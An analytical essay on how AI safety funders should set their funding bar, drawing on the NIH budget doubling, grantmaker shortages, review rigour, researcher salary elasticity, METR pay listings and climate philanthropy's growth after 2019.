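| Awards | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 |
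| Success rate | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| Success rate on first submission | 18.7% | 17.0% | 7.9% |
| Average award | $217,000 | $345,000 | $360,000 |

NIH's success rate hardly changed when its budget doubled. The rate would have roughly doubled if NIH had received the same applications each year and made grants of the same size. But the average award grew by 59%, partly because research costs were rising, so the number of awards grew by only 30%. Applications grew nearly as much, by 26%. The funding bar may still have fallen if the new applications were weaker, but the success rate alone isn't enough to tell.

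Grants became harder to win when budget growth stopped. From 2003 to 2006, the budget rose by about 5% before inflation, but applications for new projects rose by 18% and awards fell by 20%. This can happen without a budget cut. If a funder spends its whole budget on grantees who all want to renew, and that budget stays flat, it can take on a new grantee only by dropping an old one.

Scientists responded to the lower odds by applying more often. The average number of submissions per award for new projects rose from 1.7 in 2003 to 2.0 in 2006. A funder that takes a rise in applications as evidence that the field can absorb more money could be misled, because some of the rise may come from the same people reapplying.

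Trainees suffered most. The number of postdocs in the biological sciences grew by 18% during the doubling, while the number of scientists leading their own projects barely changed. About three quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs in the 1970s, but by the 2000s no more than 20–30% could expect a position in academic research. The number of postdocs had already been rising quickly since the early 1980s, and the doubling brought in more people just before the money levelled off.

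Freeman and Van Reenen found little clear evidence that doubling the NIH budget increased scientific output. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999, though nobody knows what would have happened without the extra money. They argue that NIH would have got more from the same money by growing gradually, because disruption rises faster than growth. If disruption rises with the square of the number of new laboratories, for example, opening 50 in one year causes five times as much disruption as opening ten a year for five years.

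### Returns per scientist

A funder with more money can also give larger grants to the people it already supports. Jeremy Berg, who ran one of NIH's institutes, compared the 2006 funding of scientists the institute supported with the number of papers they published from 2007 to 2010. The correlation was only 0.14, and productivity began to fall once a scientist had more than about $600,000 to $750,000. In 2017, Michael Lauer, then NIH's head of external research, and colleagues also reported diminishing returns. That year NIH proposed limiting each scientist to the equivalent of about three R01s, but it dropped the plan within weeks after researchers objected.

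The critics had a point, because Berg credited every paper to NIH even though many scientists also had other funding. Well-funded scientists may also do more expensive work, such as clinical studies, that produces fewer but more important papers. An average across thousands of laboratories gives a funder a reason to check what a larger grant would add, but it doesn't show that a particular excellent laboratory has too much money.

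### What carries over to AI safety

Safety funders probably can't rank strong applications better than NIH reviewers can, since they often have fewer people assessing each one. That strengthens the earlier case for settling close calls quickly and looking for good applications that scored poorly. About 1% of the grants in the 2015 study were funded despite percentiles worse than 50, mostly because NIH staff had overruled the reviewers, and those grants did better than their scores predicted.

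Safety funders could also use the discontinuity method. The Long-Term Future Fund scored hundreds of applications a year against a numerical threshold, so its successor or a similar fund could compare applicants who just passed with those who just missed. With 100 people on each side, the difference between 60% and 40% still working on safety two years later would stand out clearly from chance, but a difference of five percentage points wouldn't. The result would help estimate how many grantees would have stayed in the field anyway, which is hard to learn from surveying them.

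The NIH doubling is a less direct guide to AI safety funding. NIH could draw on thousands of scientists who had already trained for years, so applications quickly rose by 26%. A safety funder may have to wait for new people to train, or accept weaker proposals in the meantime. The case for gradual growth is also weaker in AI safety. Spreading an increase over ten years would delay medical research somewhat, but a safety funder who expects transformative AI within five years could miss the period when the money matters most by growing that slowly.

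The danger from a sudden stop seems at least as great, however. NIH's budget grew by about 14% a year during the doubling, while Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety roughly tripled in a single year. If the expected AI wealth doesn't arrive, people who entered the field in 2026 could compete for renewals in 2028 just as funding levels off. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest that research institutions set aside part of each grant to support scientists when budgets stop growing. A safety funder could similarly keep a reserve for renewals, though this would slightly raise its bar for new grants now.

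## Allowing for a shortage of grantmakers

So far, we have only required a grant to be worth the money it costs. But it also takes up the time of grantmakers, who have to find the project, check the people behind it, argue for it inside the funder and keep in touch after the money goes out. If a funder has more money than its staff have time to grant, some good projects will go unfunded.

### Pricing staff time

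Earlier, a grant's net value was the good it does minus the product of its cost and the bar. A funder that is also short of staff has to subtract a price for their hours. It should make a grant only if

good done ≥ (cost × bar) + (hours × value of an hour)

The value of an hour of staff time is the good that the last available hour would do on other grants, just as the funding bar is the good that the last dollar does.

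Suppose a funder has plenty of money, but its staff have only 250 hours for new grants. Any money it saves would buy 3 units of good per million dollars.

| Grant | Cost | Units of good | Units per $1M | Hours | Units gained over saving the money | Gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory renewal | $10M | 50 | 5 | 50 | 20 | 0.4 |
| New auditing organisation | $5M | 40 | 8 | 200 | 25 | 0.125 |
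| New fellowship | $1M | 10 | 10 | 100 | 7 | 0.07 |
| Student project | $100,000 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.7 | 0.035 |

The fellowship does twice as much good per dollar as the renewal, but the renewal gains almost six times as much per hour. The funder gains the most, 45 units, by spending its 250 hours on the renewal and the auditing organisation. If it ranked grants by good per dollar, it would start with the fellowship and the student project. It would then have time for the renewal but not the auditing organisation, and its total gain would be only 27.7 units.

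An hour is therefore worth between 0.07 and 0.125 units. If it is worth 0.1, the fellowship would have to yield 13 units, 3 for the money and 10 for the time, but it yields only 10. The bar per million dollars is 3.5 units for the renewal, 7 for the auditing organisation, 13 for the fellowship and 23 for the student project. A funder short of staff can end up with a much higher bar for small, unfamiliar grants without deciding to set one.

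A higher bar for small grants makes sense only if the funder counts what those grants might lead to. In the earlier example, the $250,000 trial was worth 7.75 units more than the same money would have bought elsewhere, enough to justify 77 hours of staff time.

A shortage of grantmakers also affects the funding bar. If the shortage lasts for years, there will still be too few grantmakers to evaluate grants when the funder tries to spend money saved now, so the last dollar is worth less. The funder should then accept less impact per dollar and require more impact per hour of grantmakers' time.

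No AI safety funder seems to publish a dollar value for its staff's time. In *What's the median amount a grantmaker gives per year?*, Raemon (2019) relayed a calculation that three large foundations, including Open Philanthropy, gave away roughly $1,000 to $3,000 per hour of staff time. Manifund counts 70 staff working on AI safety at Coefficient Giving, so a budget of $1 billion would come to about $7,000 per hour. Time has probably become scarcer relative to money, but these figures are averages, and the rule depends on the value of the last hour.

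### How few grantmakers there are

Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient's AI governance team, estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Including programme leaders and advisers raised his estimate to 70–90. Manifund's staff numbers, which seem to cover more kinds of work, add up to about 110. Dividing the field's expected $1.85 billion for 2026 by these counts gives $17 million to $62 million per person.

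Hazell regularly saw Coefficient reject or delay proposals that plausibly cleared its bar, mostly because it had too few people to assess them. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser wrote that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would likely move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money would usually "just sit in an account for another year".

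Money left unspent for lack of grantmakers still has some value. With a 20% chance each year that money stops being useful and a 5% return, as in an earlier example, a one-year delay loses 16% of the money's value, or $4.8 million on $30 million. A five-year delay loses about $17 million. Delay does more harm when the opportunity disappears. 80,000 Hours describes two researchers who left a major AI company to start an organisation with Coefficient's money. Both had other offers, and a Coefficient grantmaker thought a slower decision would probably have lost them.

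All of these people had a reason to stress the shortage. Muehlhauser was recruiting, Hazell was promoting grantmaking as a career, and Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours. The complaint isn't new. In an earlier hiring post, *New roles on my team*, the head of Open Philanthropy's technical safety team estimated that with more staff, the team could at least double its giving of about $25 million a year.

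The best evidence comes from that team's growth. Mendel (2025), in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, reported that the team had tripled its staff in a year, to three grant investigators. Its grants rose from $40 million to over $140 million, and the team thought its impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If a shortage of good projects had been the main limit, the extra money should have gone to noticeably worse grants. But the team was judging its own work, and the field was growing at the same time.

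### Whether more grantmakers would help

Scott Alexander, the blogger whose comment told Muehlhauser that five well-known groups could absorb an extra $10 million, had also worked as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund hires people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars in grants. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient could do the same, and that if grantmaking is too hard for short-term hires, the fund may be doing harm and should stop.

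Only two of the four reasons Muehlhauser gave for such gaps involve a shortage of staff: the queue and the time it takes to reassess grantees with new uses for money. The other two were Coefficient's bar and grantees' wish for other donors. He added that Coefficient sometimes knew something discouraging about a Survival and Flourishing Fund grantee that a part-time recommender might not know. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient had already funded almost all of Alexander's five examples, most of them within the past year.

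Any of these reasons could explain a particular gap, but a staff shortage is a weak explanation for gaps at well-known organisations. Adding $10 million to a grantee that Coefficient already knows should take few staff hours per dollar, like the laboratory renewal in the example, so a funder short of staff should make such grants first. If Coefficient still doesn't make one for a long time, it is more likely that the grant falls below its bar or that the grantee wants other donors. Coefficient could help other funders by telling them which reason applies, as one commenter suggested.

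Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, doubted that the field needed more grantmakers. He extrapolated from older counts to estimate that about 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety, and assumed there are 50 grantmakers, which gives 28 workers for each. If a typical organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker has fewer than three organisations to look after. Many of those workers are at AI companies or in government and need no grant, so the load could be even lighter.

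A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the relevant number was how many people could work on safety if funded. Renewals also take time when grantmakers help with plans and hiring. One grantmaker, for example, had worked closely with Heron AI Security on a list of pressing problems in information security. Abramovitch was unconvinced, and thought that if money is plentiful and good projects are scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should leave to run projects themselves.

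His ratio can't settle the question because it counts existing jobs, and new grantmakers would spend much of their time creating more. The disagreement therefore depends mostly on whether grantmakers are good at creating jobs.

### Active grantmaking

In active grantmaking, a funder chooses a gap in the field and recruits someone to fill it, instead of waiting for applications. Muehlhauser expected the new hires on his team to spend most of their time on this and on working out strategy. The gaps he listed included a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. Coefficient had closed an open call for AI governance proposals to free up staff.

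An application has to come from someone who has both a good idea and the ability to carry it out. *What's wrong with grantmaking* argues that a grantmaker can instead supply the idea and look for a founder. Mendel gives a partial example. A researcher asked for $10,000 of computing time, and Mendel encouraged him to think bigger. The researcher and a colleague received a $1 million grant and founded Theorem, a company that works on proving software correct. They say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant.

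Theorem later raised money at one of the highest valuations in its start-up programme, but a valuation doesn't measure how much a company reduces the risk from AI. Grantmakers also choose which successes to describe. Aaron Scher, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, wanted much more evidence that active grantmaking works, because in his experience most field-building is hard. Another commenter, Buhl, had found from incubating projects that starting one organisation yourself usually achieves more than getting others to start a couple. It is hard to pass on a vision, and most people with enough talent are already doing something as good.

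In the example, the new auditing organisation needed to yield 35 units to justify the money and 200 hours spent on it, and its expected yield was 40. If grantmakers overestimate their chances of finding a good founder by a fifth, the true yield is about 33 and they should spend the time on other grants. Funders could check their estimates by recording how many hours they put into each search and how many of the resulting organisations they would fund again.

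Coefficient Giving is now making a large bet on active grantmaking through Project Tailwind, a call for founders launched in September 2026. *About Project Tailwind* describes using talent scouts, paying a bounty for successful referrals and approaching people directly. The project's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists grants of $200,000 to $2 million for developing an idea over 9 to 18 months, up to $20 million for launching an organisation, and sometimes more than $200 million for expanding one. The smallest grants can serve as trials. But successful recruiting may take able people away from existing safety organisations, and the funder should subtract what they would have achieved there from the benefits of their new work.

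### Saving time on each grant

A funder can save a lot of time by making larger grants. In 2026, Coefficient gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It was Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, and it equals about 90 grants of the average size that Manifund's figures imply for 2025. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the process took six weeks. A typical Open Philanthropy investigation used to take one to three months.

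One bad decision about a grant that size can waste as much money as dozens of ordinary mistakes. Resolution's grant limits the potential waste a little, because $52 million of it depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs.

Longer grants also save time, but they give the funder fewer chances to stop. Suppose a grantee costs $1 million a year and has a 10% chance each year of ceasing to do useful work. Replacing three one-year grants with one three-year grant saves two 50-hour reviews, worth 10 units at the earlier value of 0.1 units an hour. On average it wastes $290,000 that yearly reviews would have saved, worth about 0.9 units at a bar of 3, so the longer grant is clearly better. If the grantee costs $50 million a year, the expected waste is worth about 44 units, and yearly reviews are better. Small grantees are therefore the best candidates for long grants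 without yearly reviews, although large ones also need the security to plan ahead.

A funder can also regrant, which means giving money to someone else who chooses the grantees. Open Philanthropy gave $12 million to FAR.AI, a research organisation, to pass on to academics and independent researchers. But according to its *Grantmaking* page, FAR.AI had so little capacity to evaluate people that it considered only researchers whom trusted experts had nominated. Regranting therefore only partly relieved the shortage, and researchers without the right contacts couldn't apply. It relieves the shortage more when the regranters are people who wouldn't become full-time grantmakers. A commenter on Mendel's post had sent Coefficient about ten names, many of them people who didn't want to give up research but were interested in regranting.

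Part-time recommenders, like those at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, have the same advantage. Another commenter on Muehlhauser's post noted that other fields usually relieve such shortages with outside reviewers. In AI safety, the people who know a subject best often work for an applicant, a competitor or an AI company, so the funder must spend some of the time it saves checking for conflicts of interest. Reviewing also takes these people away from their own research.

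The obvious remedy is to hire more grantmakers. More than 1,500 people applied in Coefficient's 2026 round for grantmakers and senior generalists, according to a rejection email that a commenter posted. But Muehlhauser said that Coefficient often hires fewer people in a round than it planned because too few candidates meet its standard, and that managers have little time to supervise more people. If an hour of a manager's time is worth four of a new hire's, someone who works 40 hours a week and needs ten hours of supervision adds nothing on net at first. That supports a high standard for a while, but as a commenter replied, it is also a reason to hire managers.

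Grantmakers don't seem to need long experience, since Muehlhauser named four colleagues hired early in their careers who had directed a lot of money within 18 months. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a fellowship in which junior grantmakers help lead real investigations, which lets Coefficient see their work before hiring them.

AI systems could take over some of grantmakers' work. One of Chen's commenters considers them superhuman at forecasting already. If that is right, they could estimate an applicant's chance of meeting a hiring target or getting a policy adopted. They would have more trouble getting private information, such as what former colleagues will say only to someone they trust. AI also makes applications easier to write, so funders have more to read. Project Tailwind uses software to filter out submissions that aren't about catastrophic risks from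 AI or that it classifies as AI-generated. The filter could reject a good founder who used AI to polish a proposal, without anyone noticing, unless staff read a random sample of what it removes.

### When lighter review is better than a lower bar

Buhl asked why Coefficient didn't make its reviews less rigorous instead of hiring. Hazell replied that AI safety funders were already making their reviews less rigorous. Coefficient Giving says it has since shortened its investigations, and that a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Hazell now works at the Astralis Foundation, whose *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) promises decisions within eight weeks on a $10 million call for proposals, with a first application that takes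 under an hour.

Whether this is wise depends on the proposals in the queue. Suppose each would cost $1 million, and half would yield 10 units while the other half would yield nothing. The funder's staff have 1,000 hours, and saved money is again worth 3 units per million dollars.

| | Full review | Light review |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per proposal | 50 | 20 |
| Proposals reviewed | 20 | 50 |
| Correct decisions | 90% | 80% |
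| Good grants made | 9 | 20 |
| Worthless grants made | 1 | 5 |
| Units gained over saving the money | 60 | 125 |

Light review doubles the gain, but it leads to five times as many worthless grants. If only one proposal in ten were good, light review would gain 1 unit, compared with 7 for full review, because most of the extra proposals would be worthless.

The answer also changes if bad grants do harm instead of merely wasting money. If each did 20 units of harm, full review would gain 40 units and light review 25. A funder can safely hurry the renewal of a training programme whose graduates it knows, but it should take longer over political advocacy that could cause a backlash or research that could speed up AI development. One commenter cited Open Philanthropy's disputed grant to OpenAI as a reason for care.

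Lowering the bar would instead let the funder approve proposals it had already reviewed and turned down. Suppose it has ten of these, each costing $1 million and worth 2.5 units. If saved money is worth 3 units per million, funding them would mean a net loss of 5 units. Even if saved money were worth nothing, funding them would add only 25 units, while switching to light review would add 110.

When many good proposals are waiting, a funder should speed up its reviews before it lowers its bar. Hazell's account suggests that Coefficient was in this position in early 2026. Once the queue is short, faster reviews would turn up few more good proposals. Spare money is then better spent on proposals the funder has already rejected, because they need almost no more staff time. Funding them makes sense if they would do more good than the same money would do later.

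## Allowing for rising salaries and other costs

Even a funder with enough grantmakers can find that a bigger budget buys less work than it expected, because the people it wants to hire become more expensive. Economists describe how the number of willing workers responds to pay with the elasticity of labour supply, ε. If ε is 1, a 1% rise in pay attracts 1% more people. When the whole field's salary budget is multiplied by k,

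pay is multiplied by k^(1 ÷ (1 + ε))

researchers are multiplied by k^(ε ÷ (1 + ε))

The two results multiply to k, since the budget is the number of researchers times their pay.

| ε | Pay after a tenfold rise in the budget | Researchers after a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.3 times as much | 1.6 times as many |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 4 | 1.6 times | 6.3 times |

An extra researcher costs more than their salary if everyone else gets a raise too. Suppose the field employs 100 researchers at $200,000 each, and ε is 1. To attract ten more, it has to raise pay by 10%. Paying 110 people $220,000 each raises its costs from $20 million to $24.2 million. The ten new researchers cost $420,000 each, because $2 million of the increase went to raises for the original 100. A grantmaker who divided $4.2 million by the new salary would have expected 19 new researchers.

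Rising pay can also make the funding bar fall faster. Suppose the rate of decline, η, is 0.5 when measured against the amount of research instead of money. Increasing the budget tenfold would lower the bar to 32% of its old level at constant pay, or to 18% if ε is 1. Under logarithmic returns, rising pay doesn't change the percentage, because having fewer researchers makes each extra one more valuable. An η fitted to past budgets may already include the effect of pay, so a funder shouldn't count it twice.

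### What happened when research budgets grew

The best-known study of this problem, Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), compared US federal spending on research and development (R&D) with scientists' and engineers' pay from 1968 to 1994, using a government survey of households. David and Hall, in *Heart of Darkness* (2000), report that a 10% increase in federal spending raised pay by about 2.2% in the short run, and infer from Goolsbee's other results that the longer-run effect was about 1%.

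*Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (Forbes ASAP, 1999) reports that pay rose for aeronautical and electrical engineers but not for civil and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence. This makes it more likely that federal money caused the rise. Employers without federal contracts also had to pay more, so they could afford less research. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well R&D policy works may be 30 to 50% too high.

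These results give rough values of ε. The government's share of US R&D fell from about 60% to 36% over the period, so 10% more federal spending added about 5% to the total, if nothing else changed. A 2.2% rise in pay then implies an ε of about 1.3, and a 1% rise implies an ε of 4. The difference is plausible because training a scientist takes years.

Later studies disagree about how much of the money goes into pay.

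- Wolff and Reinthaler (2008), in *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited*, found that subsidies raised business research spending by about 20% more than they raised research employment. If the whole gap was pay, ε was about 5.
- Lokshin and Mohnen (2012), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, studied a Dutch scheme that covers part of researchers' wages. A 10% increase in the covered fraction raised pay by 2% in the short run and 2.4% in the long run, so the effect didn't fade.
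- Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, found that 10% more public R&D led to 5 to 6% more private R&D. An earlier version of their paper suggested that most of this reflected extra research jobs and not just higher pay.
- Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025), in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, found that a 1% rise in the value of patents in a field attracted only 0.14% more inventors to it.

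At an ε of 0.14, a budget ten times as large would fund 1.3 times as many researchers at 7.5 times the pay. But that study measured the value of inventors' patents, not their salaries, so it may understate how many people would move for a raise. An ε of around 1 seems reasonable for a funder planning a sudden increase, with a higher value if the increase takes many years.

### What safety groups pay

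There seems to be no recent pay survey covering AI safety, but METR has advertised its salaries for several years. In May 2024, METR offered research engineers $180,000–420,000, while another of its listings had a range of $209,000–555,000. By December 2025, the range in its *Research Stream Lead* listing was $250,000–450,000.

METR has since merged its researcher jobs, from engineer to stream lead, into one listing. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, which appears to be an early version of that listing, also listed a salary of $250,000–450,000. In March 2026, METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) listed $285,548–503,116, and METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* listed almost the same range in August. The apparent rise in pay depends on which older job we compare with the March range.

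| Older listing | Change at the bottom of the range | Change at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Research engineer, 2024 | +59% | +20% |
| The other 2024 listing | +37% | −9% |
| The same job, earlier version | +14% | +12% |

The last row is the best guide to a general rise in salaries, because the job title stayed the same. Part of the 59% increase could be due to METR no longer hiring less experienced engineers, in which case it is paying partly for more experience. A funder could separate the two effects by asking grantees how pay has changed for people who stayed in the same job.

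Advertised salary ranges also don't cover all pay. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* listing on another job board says METR might pay exceptional researchers much more than the stated maximum. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with top AI companies, but those companies can also offer shares.

METR's salaries aren't typical of non-profits. According to Ellis' *Center for AI Safety H1B Salaries*, which collects visa filings, the Center for AI Safety filed for two research engineers in 2025, at about $102,000 and $120,000. Two filings are too few to establish the Center's usual pay, but even the higher figure is less than half of METR's minimum. A funder that assumed one salary for the whole field could misjudge how many people a grant will pay for by a factor of two or more.

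### Whether donors or companies are raising pay

Companies were raising pay for similar people before most of the new philanthropic money arrived. Carta, which manages share records for start-ups, reported in *AI Engineer Salaries Up 8.8 Percent in Just Six Months* (2025) that the top of the salary range for AI engineers rose 8.8% in six months at start-ups worth less than $100 million, while the average start-up salary rose less than 2%. Carta found an even larger increase in equity. At the smallest companies in its *How AI is changing the compensation game for VC-backed startups* (2026), the median share grant for AI and machine learning engineers rose 59% between January 2024 and February 2026.

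If safety researchers formed a separate labour market with an ε of 1, tripling the field's budget would raise pay by 73%. METR's like-for-like pay rise was 12–14%. Even if philanthropy caused all of that rise, ε would be about 8. That figure probably overstates ε, because funders committed much of the 2026 money after March and grantees will spend it over several years. But company demand could explain the whole rise, so there is little sign so far that donors are driving up engineers' pay.

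Safety groups are also small employers in this market. Anthropic alone employs nearly four times as many people as the 1,400 Abramovitch estimated work on AI safety. A non-profit hiring a capable machine learning engineer mostly has to accept the pay companies have set, and can hire several more without changing it. Donors are more likely to raise pay for people with scarce experience in the field, such as those who can lead a safety research team. Companies want these people too. Thinknum's *OpenAI salary data reveals new strategic focus on AI Safety and Security* lists Safety Systems among OpenAI's largest hiring groups.

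Funders could test this the way Goolsbee did, by comparing jobs that the money affects differently. Companies have little need for people who run student fellowships, so a sharp rise in pay for that job would suggest that philanthropy is the cause. If only engineers' pay rises, the cause is probably company demand.

The reason salaries rise matters for the bar. If companies raise engineers' pay by 13%, each salary dollar buys about 12% less work, and a funder can't avoid this by increasing its budget more slowly. If salaries are rising because donors are bidding against each other, slower growth would help, as would training more people. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, considered the same choice for governments. Suppose training makes 10% more people willing to do safety work at any given salary. With a fixed budget and an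 ε of 1, the field would employ about 5% more people at about 5% lower pay. Counting graduates would therefore overstate the field's growth by about a factor of two, unless budgets grew too.

### Whether to pay more

AIM, the charity incubator formerly called Charity Entrepreneurship, works outside AI safety but has published unusually frank evidence about low pay. Until 2026, its staff earned roughly £42,000–55,000. AIM says it lost its preferred candidate at least three times in 18 months over a salary gap of about £5,000 a year. In an April survey, 35% of staff said they would be at least somewhat likely to look for another job within a year if their salary didn't change.

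Paying those three candidates what they wanted would have cost about £15,000 a year, while a £5,000 raise for all of AIM's 20 or more staff would have cost over £100,000. AIM now asks staff to propose a salary based on what they need, within a range of £40,000–90,000 in London. Average pay rose by about £10,000, and staff asked for well below the maximum. This system lets AIM pay more to people who would otherwise leave, without paying everyone the same, but it depends on staff showing restraint. People who join because of the higher range may ask for more than those who joined when pay was low.

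Other employers find it harder to pay selectively. Meta made enormous offers to AI researchers in 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match them because that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war*. He said staff were staying anyway. If so, many care about things besides salary, and a non-profit may not have to match company pay in full, though Anthropic shares may also have kept staff there.

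Hiring someone away from work that makes AI more capable may have a second benefit, which is slowing that work down. The company will usually hire a replacement, so the slowdown is limited to the difference in productivity between the two people. The effect is larger when researchers are scarce. In David and Hall's simplest model, the number of researchers is fixed, so each one the government hires leaves one fewer for companies. They were studying this as a possible downside of public research, but a safety funder might welcome the same effect on companies' capabilities teams, though not on their safety teams.

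Higher pay also leaves less money for other uses, such as hiring more researchers. With $6 million a year for salaries, a laboratory can employ 30 researchers at $200,000 or 20 at $300,000, so the better-paid group has to be 50% more productive per person to match the larger group's output. If each researcher also needs $200,000 a year of computing power and support, the same $6 million covers 15 people or 12, and the better-paid group only has to be 25% more productive per person. High salaries are therefore easier to justify where each researcher uses a lot of other resources, including managers' time.

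Raises meant only to keep people can be poor value. Suppose a group gives each of its 20 researchers a $50,000 raise, for a total of $1 million a year. Departures fall from four a year to two, and the group would have lost a year of research with each departure. It is therefore paying $500,000 for each year of research saved. If it can hire equally good people for $250,000 a year, it would get more research by spending the money on them instead. But the raises may be a bargain if the two people they keep are team leaders whom the group couldn't replace for several years.

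High pay at well-funded groups also puts pressure on smaller ones, which may lose staff or have to ask donors for more. Higher salaries for employees could also discourage people from founding organisations. A commenter raised this with AIM because many of its seed grants are too small to pay two founders £90,000 each. AIM replied that founders and employees are mostly different people, and that better pay should attract more of both.

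*The dangers of high salaries within EA organisations* raises the concern that high pay will attract people who care less about the mission. This matters more in safety research than in most jobs, because a funder can't easily check whether someone is working on the important problem or on one that will produce an impressive paper. But one commenter replied that recruiters should judge motivation directly, because willingness to accept low pay is a poor guide to it. AIM came to a similar view from experience. In its survey, 47% of staff relied on a partner, family or friends to make their finances work, so low pay had been selecting partly for people with that support.

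One commenter on a related post, *Jobs at EA organizations are overpaid, here is why*, worried that such jobs offered too good a combination of pay, benefits and impact. Another replied that non-profits would lose more by failing to recruit people who care about money than they would save by paying less. The reply seems right for engineers with offers from companies. The worry is more convincing for jobs that already attract hundreds of good applicants, because a raise would mostly go to people who would have taken the job anyway.

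This supports paying more where a group keeps losing its first-choice candidates, but not raising pay across the field just because donors have more money. A funder can apply its bar by treating a raise as a separate part of the grant and asking who would leave, or never join, without it. It should also ask whether the group could keep paying the higher salaries if its budget stopped growing. Pay is hard to cut, so raises made during a boom could add to the adjustment costs that Freeman and Van Reenen found when growth in NIH's budget ended.

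### Computing power and AI labour

Safety groups buy so little of the world's computing power that they barely affect its price. If a laboratory splits its budget evenly between computing power and salaries, a tenfold increase in budgets across the field would buy it ten times as much computing power but, at an ε of 1, only 3.2 times as many researchers. If the two contribute equally to its research, output might rise about 5.6-fold, compared with 3.2-fold for a laboratory that spends only on people. But AI companies buy enough computing power to push the price up, and safety groups then pay more for the same experiments.

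AI systems that can do research offer a more important way around the shortage of people, because a funder can buy more of their work without bidding up salaries. If AI could replace researchers entirely, research would grow about as fast as spending, at least until the field ran out of computing power or useful questions.

The gain is smaller if each project still needs a person to choose the question and judge the results. Suppose AI does nine tenths of the work on every project, so each researcher can run ten projects instead of one. The field then gets ten times as much research from its present staff. But if salaries are still its main cost, a tenfold budget again buys only 3.2 times as many researchers, and therefore 3.2 times as many projects. AI increases output at every budget without changing how fast output grows with the budget.

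AI may also raise the pay of the people who direct it, since a researcher who can use it to run ten projects is worth more to companies too. The growth in share grants that Carta recorded up to February 2026 suggests AI tools hadn't yet reduced demand for the engineers who build AI. A funder that expects AI labour to solve its hiring problem should check whether its grantees can expand their research without hiring more senior people. If they can't, the supply of those people still limits how much more research a larger budget will buy.

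## Climate philanthropy after 2019 as a comparison

Climate philanthropy has already been through a rapid rise in funding. Foundations gave about 3.5 times as much in 2024 as in 2019, while AI safety's annual funding grew by almost the same factor between 2025 and 2026 alone. The climate totals come mainly from ClimateWorks, a foundation that distributes other donors' money to climate groups and reports on the field each year. Its own donors include the Bezos Earth Fund, one of the funders it tracks (Beasley 2023, *Climate philanthropy report shows 'disappointing' lack of funding*). ClimateWorks also urges people to give more, so its totals deserve more trust than its opinion of how well the money works.

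### How much donors gave

The table shows giving for climate change mitigation, or work to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. The foundation totals for 2019 to 2023 come from *Funding trends 2024* (Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues, 2024). The 2024 figures come from *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026) and *Funding trends 2026* (ClimateWorks, 2026).

| Year | Foundations | Foundations and individuals |
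|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $0.9B | – |
| 2019 | $1.7B | $5–9B |
| 2020 | $2.3B | $6–10B |
| 2021 | $3.4B | $7.5–12.5B |
| 2022 | $4.2B | $7.8–12.8B |
| 2023 | $4.8B | $9.3–15.8B |
| 2024 | $6.0B | $11.7–18.4B |

Foundation giving grew by about 17% a year from 2015 to 2019 and by 29% a year after that, with the fastest growth, 48%, in 2021. Totals that include individuals are much rougher because ClimateWorks estimates them from market research. Its estimate of individual giving in 2023 ranges from $5 billion to $11 billion, and that $6 billion difference is larger than total foundation giving that year.

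ClimateWorks counts money when donors pay it, where it knows the payment dates, so a $50 million gift spread over ten years counts as $5 million a year. Most of the AI safety figures include the whole commitment in the year a funder makes it. By ClimateWorks' method, Coefficient's $68 million grant to Epoch AI would add about $23 million to each of three years. Counting payments would therefore make AI safety's jump in 2026 look smaller and its growth appear to last longer.

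### Pledges and payments

Donors made several commitments of $1 billion or more.

| Announced | Donor | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A group of 29 philanthropies | $4B, raised to $6B in 2020 when others joined | To 2025 |
| 2020 | Jeff Bezos, founder of Amazon | $10B | To 2030 |
| 2021 | Laurene Powell Jobs, investor and philanthropist | $3.5B | Ten years |
| 2021 | Nine foundations, for conserving 30% of the planet | $5B | To 2030 |
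| 2022 | The Doerr family, mainly for a new school at Stanford | $1B | – |
| 2023 | The Rockefeller Foundation | $1B | Five years |

Bezos made his first grants, worth $791 million, nine months after his $10 billion pledge. CleanTechnica's *Jeff Bezos Rolls Out First Tranche Of Earth Fund Money* (2020) reports that five established groups, including the Environmental Defense Fund and the World Wildlife Fund, received $100 million each. The Bezos Earth Fund then slowed down. *What's inside the $10B Bezos Earth Fund?* (Si, 2024) puts its total grants at $1.7 billion by May 2024. *Jeff Bezos promised $10 billion for climate and nature by 2030* (Lake, 2026) puts them at about $2.4 billion by late September 2026, or 24% of the pledge after more than six years.

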